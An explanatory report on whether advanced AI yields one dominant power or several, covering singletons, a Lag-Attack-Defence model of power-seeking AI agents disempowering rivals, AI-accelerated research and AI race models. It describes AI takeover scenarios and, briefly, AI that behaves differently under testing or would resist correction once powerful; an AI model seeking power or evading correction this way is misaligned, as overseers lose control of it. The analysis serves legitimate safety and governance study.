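# One dominant AI power or many: how surveillance and the distribution of power shape the long-run future

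## What do "unipolar" and "multipolar" mean when the power comes from AI?

Wealth, industry and armed force have long determined which states have power over others. Artificial intelligence may come to matter as much as any of these, since AI systems that do research, write software and plan military operations add to all three. How much it will matter is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public statements of AI researchers and company heads into three camps. The dominance camp expects the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction camp expects people to lose control of such AI, and then to die out or survive with no say in their own affairs. The replacement camp expects AI to take over much human work while leaving the world's economic and political order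 recognisable.

Anyone who takes the dominance camp seriously has to ask whether one dominant power would be better or worse than several competing ones. Surveillance matters here because AI makes it much cheaper to watch people. A government that can watch everyone may catch a lone person making a pandemic pathogen, but it can also find every dissident. Its neighbours may find this new ability reassuring or frightening.

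### Poles and singletons

A pole is an actor strong enough that no other actor can simply impose its will on it. It may be a state, an alliance, a company or, in principle, an AI system that no one controls. An outcome is unipolar if one actor dominates all the others, and multipolar if two or more poles persist and none can subdue the rest. Multipolar here therefore includes a world with exactly two poles, which political scientists call bipolar.

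Political scientists use "unipolar" in a milder sense, to describe the world after 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. In *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011–12), Monteiro noted that American defence spending was close to half of the world's total and that the American navy was superior to all others combined. He still called the system anarchic, meaning that no authority stood above its states. Eight other nuclear powers, from Russia and China down to North Korea, had a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if attacked, and weaker states could often follow their own policies. If the United States had been able to control how all other states behaved abroad, Monteiro would have called it a hegemon, and his theory of unipolarity would no longer have applied.

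By the definition above, at least Russia and China were still poles in the 1990s. In the debate about AI, a unipolar outcome is a much stronger condition than American primacy was, so evidence about how peaceful or durable that primacy was should be applied to AI only with care.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

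Many kinds of arrangement qualify as a singleton. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody notices from day to day because it only enforces a few background conditions. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to hold the same basic values, or in which a moral code has spread everywhere because its followers give one another preferential treatment. Neither of these last two involves conquest. An actor that dominates all others is not yet a singleton if a coup or a newcomer could still bring it down.

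Bostrom wanted one word for such different things because they can all solve global coordination problems, in which each party acting for itself leaves everyone worse off. Arms races are his leading example. He also worries about a race to colonise space that would burn up its resources, and about evolutionary pressures that could lead a population to a horrible outcome that nobody was in a position to prevent. The disadvantage of a singleton is that everyone's future depends on it. A state that ruins its economy today may lose its people to emigration or fall behind its competitors, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no competitors, and its people would have nowhere else to go or to compare it with. Bostrom suggests that a good one might keep a variety of societies inside itself for this reason.

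Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence is that political organisation has grown in scale, from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. He adds that better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a central authority, but concedes that cryptography could work against one. The historical trend seems weak support for the last step, because fear of neighbours drove much of that growth and a world state would have none. The prediction is also easy to satisfy, because it has no deadline and a peaceful convergence of values would make it true. Bostrom does not make the far narrower claim that AI will put one company or government in charge within a few decades. He writes only that a singleton is a plausible outcome in many scenarios where one agency gains a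 decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, and he gives no dates for such a breakthrough.

### Number, kind and internal checks

Arguments about AI and power often conflate three things that can vary independently: how many poles there are, what kind of actor each one is, and how far anyone inside a pole can restrain its leaders. A democratic world republic would be a singleton whose voters could dismiss its government. The world of George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is multipolar, with three superstates fighting an endless war that none can win, and each is a totalitarian dictatorship. Someone who opposes a single AI power because it would be a tyranny is objecting to the absence of checks, and needs to explain why a single power would lack them. Someone who trusts competition between powers to protect the people living under them likewise needs to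 explain why it would do so.

The kind of actor matters because constitutions and treaties deal with states, and the next pole might not be a state. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a company could become one. Suppose AI speeds up AI research so much that a company with a lead of a few months ends up with systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Police forces and armies would then need that company's AI to protect them against AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive instead of the legal chain of command, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. As Cotra says, all of this depends on the speed-up being fast. A government that saw it coming could also nationalise the company first, which would make the state the pole.

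### Superintelligence, alignment and lock-in

Most of these scenarios involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2017 edition) contains nearly the same definition. Some experts reserve the term for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. Alignment largely determines who the pole is. An aligned superintelligence makes its owner powerful, even if the owner's intentions are bad. A misaligned one could become the pole itself, with power over even the government or company that built it. According to Amadori and colleagues, this is where the dominance and extinction camps disagree. The two camps broadly agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will get, but only the dominance camp expects the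 operators to stay in control.

The dominance camp's central idea is the decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination if it chooses. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, yet Monteiro does not class it as a lone great power in those years, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces across Europe and Asia. If the holder of such a lead declined to use it, or used it to bargain for a treaty, several poles might remain. Whether AI would give anyone such a lead depends largely on how fast it improves and how quickly rivals catch up.

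Lock-in happens when some values or institutions become so entrenched that they last for a very long time. A singleton is the most obvious way this could come about. Bostrom thought one might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. Several poles could also produce lock-in, for instance by dividing up territory in space under terms that none of them could risk reopening. If lock-in is possible, the politics of the next few decades could shape the far future.

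### Watching one's own people and watching rivals

A government or company conducts domestic surveillance when it monitors the people under its power. A power monitors its rivals when it observes their capabilities, by spying or by agreed inspection. Verification is monitoring that the parties to an agreement use to check that everyone is keeping it.

Domestic surveillance and the monitoring of rivals use many of the same tools. Software that can process a foreign ministry's intercepted messages can also process a citizen's. But domestic surveillance shifts power between rulers and ruled, so it mainly affects the checks inside a pole. Monitoring rivals changes what the poles know about each other, and it can change how many of them survive. A government that learns its rival is months away from a decisive strategic advantage might offer a treaty or bomb the rival's data centres. If it learns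 that the rival is far from such an advantage, it can safely slow down. Under a singleton, all monitoring is domestic because no rivals remain.

### Who holds AI power in late 2026

Whether AI power is unipolar or multipolar depends on whether one counts companies or countries. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, and these models are close in capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Anthropic had the top score in November 2026, at 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). On November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second at about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched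 the current version of the index, Google's best model scored 50 and the leader scored 58.

Other tests rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, but found it bad at software engineering. For slightly older models, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported scores on the research group Epoch AI's index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In June, Cotra judged that the three companies had been within a few months of each other for about two years.

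These rankings cover only released models. A company that meant to exploit a lead would have good reason not to release its best system, so the rankings are least informative about the case that worries Cotra.

Chinese companies are some months behind, at least in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

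The lag looks longer on some other measures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. For cyber capabilities, which bear more directly on conflict, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. When Artificial Analysis revised its index to base 60% of it on private questions or withheld answers, the gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Public tests may have made the open models look better than they are, though the revision also changed the tasks.

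The gap between the two countries is much wider in computing hardware. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined computing power of the chips that train and run AI models) at about 75% in May 2025, and China's at 15%. Segal, who directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the AI world bipolar, though on these figures, now a year and a half old, the bipolarity is lopsided. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all hope for a strong position in some part of the supply chain, such as energy or data centres. Segal doubts that they could ever catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.

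The American government leads in AI mostly through companies it does not own. It spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, Segal reports, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Relations with the companies can be hostile. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as American forces used its Claude model to support operations in Iran. Anthropic remains subject to American law, so it is not a pole in the sense defined above, but the episode suggests that the armed forces already find its product hard to give up. For the past decade China has pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy that speeds the flow of technologies with both civilian and military uses, including AI, to the People's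 Liberation Army.

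## Would advanced AI leave one dominant actor or several?

The first actor to build very powerful AI will dominate if it can disable its rivals before they can protect themselves; otherwise, several powers will survive. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, presents a simple mathematical model of this race. The competitors in the model are AI agents that seek power to achieve their own goals. Much, but not all, of the reasoning also applies to companies and governments that use obedient AI.

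### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an agent's creation to the point where it acts on its own and could start planning an attack or a defence. Every agent has the same takeoff time.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the first agent the second one begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an agent needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack. An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has no defence in place.
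- Defence time (DT) is how long an agent needs, after takeoff, to set up a defence. A finished defence stops every attack.

Start the clock when the first agent begins its takeoff. Its attack can come at TT + AT at the earliest. The second agent starts later by the lag, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first agent wins if its attack comes before that defence. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the condition for a unipolar outcome:

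AT < LT + DT

The lag makes the race harder for the second agent. Suppose an attack takes three weeks and a defence only two. The second agent still loses if it is more than a week behind.

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also put probability distributions on them. If all three are normally distributed, so is LT + DT − AT, and the probability of a unipolar outcome is the probability that this sum is above zero. They give two examples, with standard deviations in brackets:

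| Mean lag | Mean attack time | Mean defence time | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | close to 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |

If the units are days, the leader in the second example is 15 days ahead and needs a month to attack. On average its attack comes 12 days too late, and it almost never wins. If it were 27 days ahead, the odds would be even, and at 36 days it would win about 98% of the time.

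The results are extreme partly because the standard deviations are small. No one can predict to within a few days how long an AI would need to disempower a rival. In the second example, increasing the standard deviation of attack time from 3 to 15 raises the probability from 0.003 to about 0.2. The examples illustrate how the model works and do not estimate how likely a unipolar outcome is.

A rougher method needs only a guess about which durations are longer. The leader wins if either the defence time or the lag is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might put a probability of 0.92 on at least one of these conditions holding, and the probability of a unipolar outcome is then at least that high.

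### Costs, uncertainty and more than two rivals

The simple model rests on eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later relax four of them: that the leader can only attack and the laggard can only defend, that both do so automatically, that each knows who is ahead, and that there are only two agents. They keep the other four: that an attack is certain either to succeed or to fail, that there is only one round, that each agent chooses without knowing the other's choice, and that the agents cannot bargain.

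An agent that weighs costs will attack only if its chance of success, p, is high enough. Write W for the value it places on winning, F for the value of a failed attack and N for the value of leaving its rival alone. It attacks if pW + (1 − p)F > N, or equivalently if

p > (N − F) / (W − F)

Suppose an agent values defeating its rival at 100, leaving the rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 20. It will attack once its chance of success exceeds 37.5%. If the threat of retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −200, the threshold rises to 83%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect an AI to value winning far above sharing power, so they predict an attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They suggest making failure worse, for example through trade that an aggressor would lose. They also suggest designing AIs that heavily discount the distant future and so have little to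 gain from total control. Nuclear-armed states already face an enormous penalty for a failed attack on each other.

Letting the laggard attack as well changes little. Its attack succeeds only if LT + AT < DT, and it has no defence against the leader while preparing the attack.

Uncertainty about who leads matters more. An agent might know that the gap is six months but think it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. If attacks take two months and defences one, its attack would succeed only if it were ahead, so its chance of success is at most one half. A rival may also already be preparing to attack, in which case failing to defend itself would be fatal. Both considerations favour defence. Secrecy about capabilities would therefore help keep power divided among several agents, at least if they cannot bargain.

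With more than two agents, the leader must satisfy the inequality against each rival, while dividing its resources and watching for more attackers. If it had a 90% chance of beating each of four rivals, and these chances were independent, it would beat all four only 66% of the time. The chances would not be independent if the rivals ran similar software with the same weaknesses, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend variety among AI systems. They are less sure about having more AI projects, because that would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI.

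The model's pessimism depends most on its assumption that rivals do not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that a laggard gains nothing from making concessions, since the leader could accept them and attack anyway. A commenter on *The polarity problem* replied that AIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break. Several AIs bound in this way would act like a single agent pursuing a compromise between their goals. Such a world would have multipolar origins but could amount to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

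The same reader expected more realistic models to favour the leader further, because a leader can use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains an example. Two projects are six months apart, and each needs nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, then three more to reach superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's AI drives most of its own improvement. This effect is missing from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defence model, in which a finished defence works against an attacker of any strength. That seems to be a flaw, since a defence that stops today's AI might be useless against the AI that the leader has six months later.

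### How long would an attack or a defence take?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw evidence from cybersecurity, where attackers have the advantage when spending is low. Suppose a system has 100 equally hidden flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one. There is only a 1% chance that they find the same one, so the attacker almost always gets in. If the defender can find and fix 95 flaws, the one the attacker finds will usually have been fixed already. AI that finds and repairs flaws automatically might therefore shift the advantage to defenders, especially if developers use it before any dangerous agent is loose.

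*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues more generally that a rival can usually block a leader's bid for domination in less time than the leader needs to achieve it. The leader also needs time to turn a breakthrough into usable power. For example, German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945.

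The definition of an attack is very hard to meet when the rivals are states. Breaking into a data centre might take days, but permanently disempowering a country with submarines and nuclear missiles could take years of weapons development and manufacturing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model suits a conflict between AI and humanity, because such a conflict would resemble a conventional war more than a cyberattack. A lead of a few months could therefore be decisive between two AI agents on the internet but matter little between two great powers, unless AI also speeds up the making of weapons.

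Speed matters because the lag need not change along with the attack and defence times. In one of the paper's examples, attack time is 100, defence time is 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader narrowly wins (100 is less than 50 + 51). If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer but the lag stays at 51, the leader loses (150 is more than 75 + 51). If faster AI instead halved the original attack and defence times, the leader's margin would grow from 1 to 26.

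### Does AI that speeds up AI research widen a lead?

In Cotra's scenario of a company overpowering the state, a lead of a few months is enough because the faster research moves, the more capability a company gains in that time. If progress doubles in speed, a rival three months behind is missing what used to be six months of progress. If progress is ten times as fast, the rival is missing what used to be two and a half years of progress.

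AI progress has already accelerated somewhat. Between August and October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

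The estimated acceleration varied widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a small sign that a leading company already takes imitation seriously and is trying to prevent it.

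Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the required labour speed-up at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

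If better AI continues to speed up the research that produces it, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Kwa, a METR researcher, is more doubtful about the size of the speed-up so far, though this is a personal view and some colleagues disagree. Faster coding helps only until other work becomes the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher gets at most twice as much done.

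Whether one actor dominates or several do, though, depends less on how fast one company's research moves than on how fast it moves relative to its rivals' research. If the leading companies all have AI assistants of about the same quality, they all speed up and their ranking may not change. The acceleration does not seem confined to Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) measures the time horizon of publicly available models, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company with a three-month lead has a model with a time horizon 1.8 times as long as its follower's. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would make the time horizon eight times as long.

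Released models so far show no sign that one developer is pulling far ahead of the rest. After a year in which Anthropic's pace apparently doubled, its best model was only slightly ahead of OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index. The lead would begin to grow when measured in time, as well as in capability, if the best AI did much better research than the second best and its owner kept it in-house. The lead could shrink if the leader reached a plateau first, as Wu suggests, and everyone else caught up.

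### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Davidson considers what would happen if AI could do all the mental and physical work that people now do in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. An economy today cannot quickly add workers, but with AI and robots it could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth might then keep getting faster. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration of this kind.

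Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy twice the size of another stays twice the size if both grow at the same rate. Davidson instead uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Let one country start with an output of 2 and another with 1, and let k be 0.01 per year. The first country is twice as large at the start, three times as large after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. At 50 years the formula gives it infinite output, so the equation can describe only a stretch of growth before physical limits set in. For the leader to end up with nearly everything, Davidson estimates, output would have to double every couple of years.

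Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to do this alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and, as the larger economy, outgrow it. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share, since Britain's economy grew eightfold relative to the world's during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about one to three, and an eightfold rise would give the United States roughly 70% of the total. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

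No country can make everything it needs, however. If the United States were cut off from ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential machines for producing chips, it would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could separate gradually, or could threaten to separate to get favourable terms. If output were doubling every year or faster, the country would soon make up a temporary loss.

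Imitation is a more serious problem for an actor trying to become dominant. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar models much easier to build. Rivals can buy access to an AI and train their own models on its output, or take apart an exported robot. Physical production is also spread around the world. Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, where those robots would then build the next generation. If several American companies were competing for the business, German firms might keep most of the profit.

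To stop this, the American government would have to ban exports that its companies badly wanted to sell, and exclude even friendly democracies. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made this effort, but is unsure whether any country would. A small group that had seized power might try. Davidson thinks the most likely case is a bloc of America and its allies that extends today's restrictions on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian states. The bloc's members might worry that a majority would later do the same to the rest, but a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them. The bloc would be a single dominant actor only if its members kept acting together.

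A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrecy would be easier once AIs do all the research, because no human employee would know enough to leak anything and a human spy could not join a team of AIs in a data centre. In this reader's view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else, provided that others neither attacked it nor imposed a severe embargo. The argument works best for software and research methods. Secrecy would do less to stop technology from spreading through products, and the physical work would still need mines, factories and power stations, most of which a small nation would not have.

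Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed the solar system's resources while it had 90% of world output could keep its advantage even after others had caught up technologically. It is much less clear whether a country with 60% of output could claim nearly everything, because the other countries would see what was at stake and might insist on a 40% share of the resources.

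### Could one company do it?

Davidson considers this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to build more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had a nine-month lead would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. If doubling took a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AI can do all human work, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note, Davidson calls faster doubling more plausible, because the company's AI would by then have improved itself well past the human level.

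One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can refuse profitable sales that would help competitors. Cotra worries about a company using its AI against the state more directly, and would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to put obeying the law ahead of obeying the company. Outsiders would have to verify that companies did both. Cotra prefers these remedies to keeping several companies level, because a tight race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe and a tie would be hard to engineer. Selling access would reduce a company's private advantage, though the company would still own the model and could learn how to improve it before anyone else.

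### What could hold a leader back?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task people can) might become a world government without anyone planning it. If alignment works, the project's board decides whom the AI obeys, and so controls the project's later systems too. If AGI soon leads to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. No one could then force the project to give power back, though it could choose to.

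The scenario depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Forethought thinks this is fairly likely, but does not claim to know how fast it would be, how long it would last or how much the project could achieve without outside suppliers. If progress were slow, or the project relied heavily on others, rivals would have time to respond.

A private company's home government can restrain it. The government starts with far more military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. For this reason, Forethought considers a company the least likely kind of actor to become a world government.

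Other countries can try to catch up with a leading state or hold it back. They can steal the model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI has learned. A theft could almost eliminate their lag overnight, though the thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and China has far fewer than the United States. During an intelligence explosion, the stolen copy would also soon be out of date. Countries that make essential parts for chip production could withhold them until the leader shared its AI. As a last resort, rivals could threaten war. These measures work only if the rivals notice the danger in time and the leader believes their threats.

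Outside checks weaken as the project grows. A coalition of governments would have more armed force than any one of them, might contain the entire chip supply chain, and would have fewer potential enemies. Yet Forethought's argument favours such a project, run by democracies, because internal checks could replace the outside ones: if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The proposal includes fixed voting shares, so that no country could gain power by rapidly growing its population, and an expiry date after which the members would renegotiate. Outsiders would receive large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to sabotage the project. Forethought claims only that the danger of an accidental world government makes these features more attractive, not that they are best overall.

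The case for democracies rests partly on a survey of people in 24 countries. Of all respondents, 64% thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. Survey answers about people's own countries are weak evidence of how a coalition with overwhelming power would behave.

RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight scenarios, which differ in how centralised AGI development is and in which countries come out stronger. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. But decentralised development could also leave the United States as the only dominant power, for example if three competing American companies all pulled far ahead of foreign developers and remained under Washington's control.

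## Why might many competing AI powers be dangerous?

If several powers survive the arrival of advanced AI, they could still harm everyone by competing. In the race to build the technology, each may neglect safety to avoid finishing second, and the winner may then lose control of its AI. Competition could also do damage more slowly. Companies and countries that keep people in charge, or spend money on anything except growth, may lose ground to those that do not.

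### How a race can make everyone careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a game between n teams, each trying to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

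The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 2, the gap between the best possible team and the worst is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. If µ is close to 0, the teams are so close in ability that the least careful one wins.

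Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest version is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Suppose all the teams have the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so the expected benefit is 0.01 × se/µ. The cost is an extra 0.01 chance of disaster if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is 0.01/n. Benefit and cost are equal when

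s = µ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Now let µ be 2 and e be 1. With two teams at complete safety, a team that made the small cut would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005, so neither has a reason to make it. With five teams, it would still gain 0.005 but would lose only 0.002, because each team has a one-in-five chance of being the one whose carelessness matters. All five keep cutting until s is 0.4, where the probability of disaster is 60%. If enmity were half as strong, they would stop at 0.8, where the probability would be 20%.

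The formulas for all three versions of the game give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for AI, so the directions in the table matter more than the percentages.

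### Why can more knowledge raise the danger?

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. With two teams and the same µ and e as before, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The more capable team always wins, so the risk is high only if both teams are weak. For example, if the stronger team has a capability of 1, it runs a 50% risk of disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger depends on how close the two best teams are in capability. Suppose e is 1, so a rival's victory is worth nothing to a team, and the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the follower's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it with a level just under 0.2. The follower would prefer that, because it would have almost a 20% chance of success. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the follower could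 not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. This creates a 70% chance of disaster, although the follower never takes the gamble. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Teams have less reason to cut safety when they don't know where they stand in the race, because a small cut is unlikely to change the result. If a team knows its rival is just behind, it can see that the same cut will decide the race.

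More knowledge and more teams don't always increase the danger. If µ and e are both low, teams that know every capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams can also reduce the danger, because they are less likely to all be weak. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

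All this knowledge is about capability. The teams cannot check one another's precautions or make agreements about them. If they could, knowledge might make the race safer, because each team would know that its restraint was not simply helping a reckless rival. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent the trust such agreements need.

### Would real competitors take these risks?

The model does not show that a single project would be safe. In the model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety, but only because the model assumes that any team willing to go slowly can achieve it. A real project might not know how to make its AI safe at any speed.

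The model also treats all safety as a disadvantage for developers, although some safety measures help to sell the product. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper, expected developers to make AI safe in at least some respects because it would otherwise not work well in the real world. Companies want AI that follows their instructions, and small accidents could frighten customers and regulators long before a large one happens.

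If precautions slowed teams down only a tenth as much, the effect in the model would be the same as raising µ from 2 to 20. For five hostile teams that know every team's capability, the probability of disaster would fall from 67% to 12%. But customers reward only the safety they can observe. An AI that deletes their files will lose sales, whereas one that would resist correction only after becoming much more powerful might sell well until then. Testing may not reveal the problem either, because current systems can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently during it.

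Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the argument to the United States and China. A country that races could lose or provoke a war, and humanity could lose control of the winning AI. They consider loss of control potentially the worst of these risks. A race leaves alignment research with less time, less money and fewer people. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and joint safety work harder.

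With many developers, the least cautious one may decide what happens to everyone. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them would go ahead. A survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could have competed with today's leading companies, so the number of serious competitors is much smaller.

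Enmity between governments could be very high. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In the model, that attitude means an enmity level (e) close to or even above 1.

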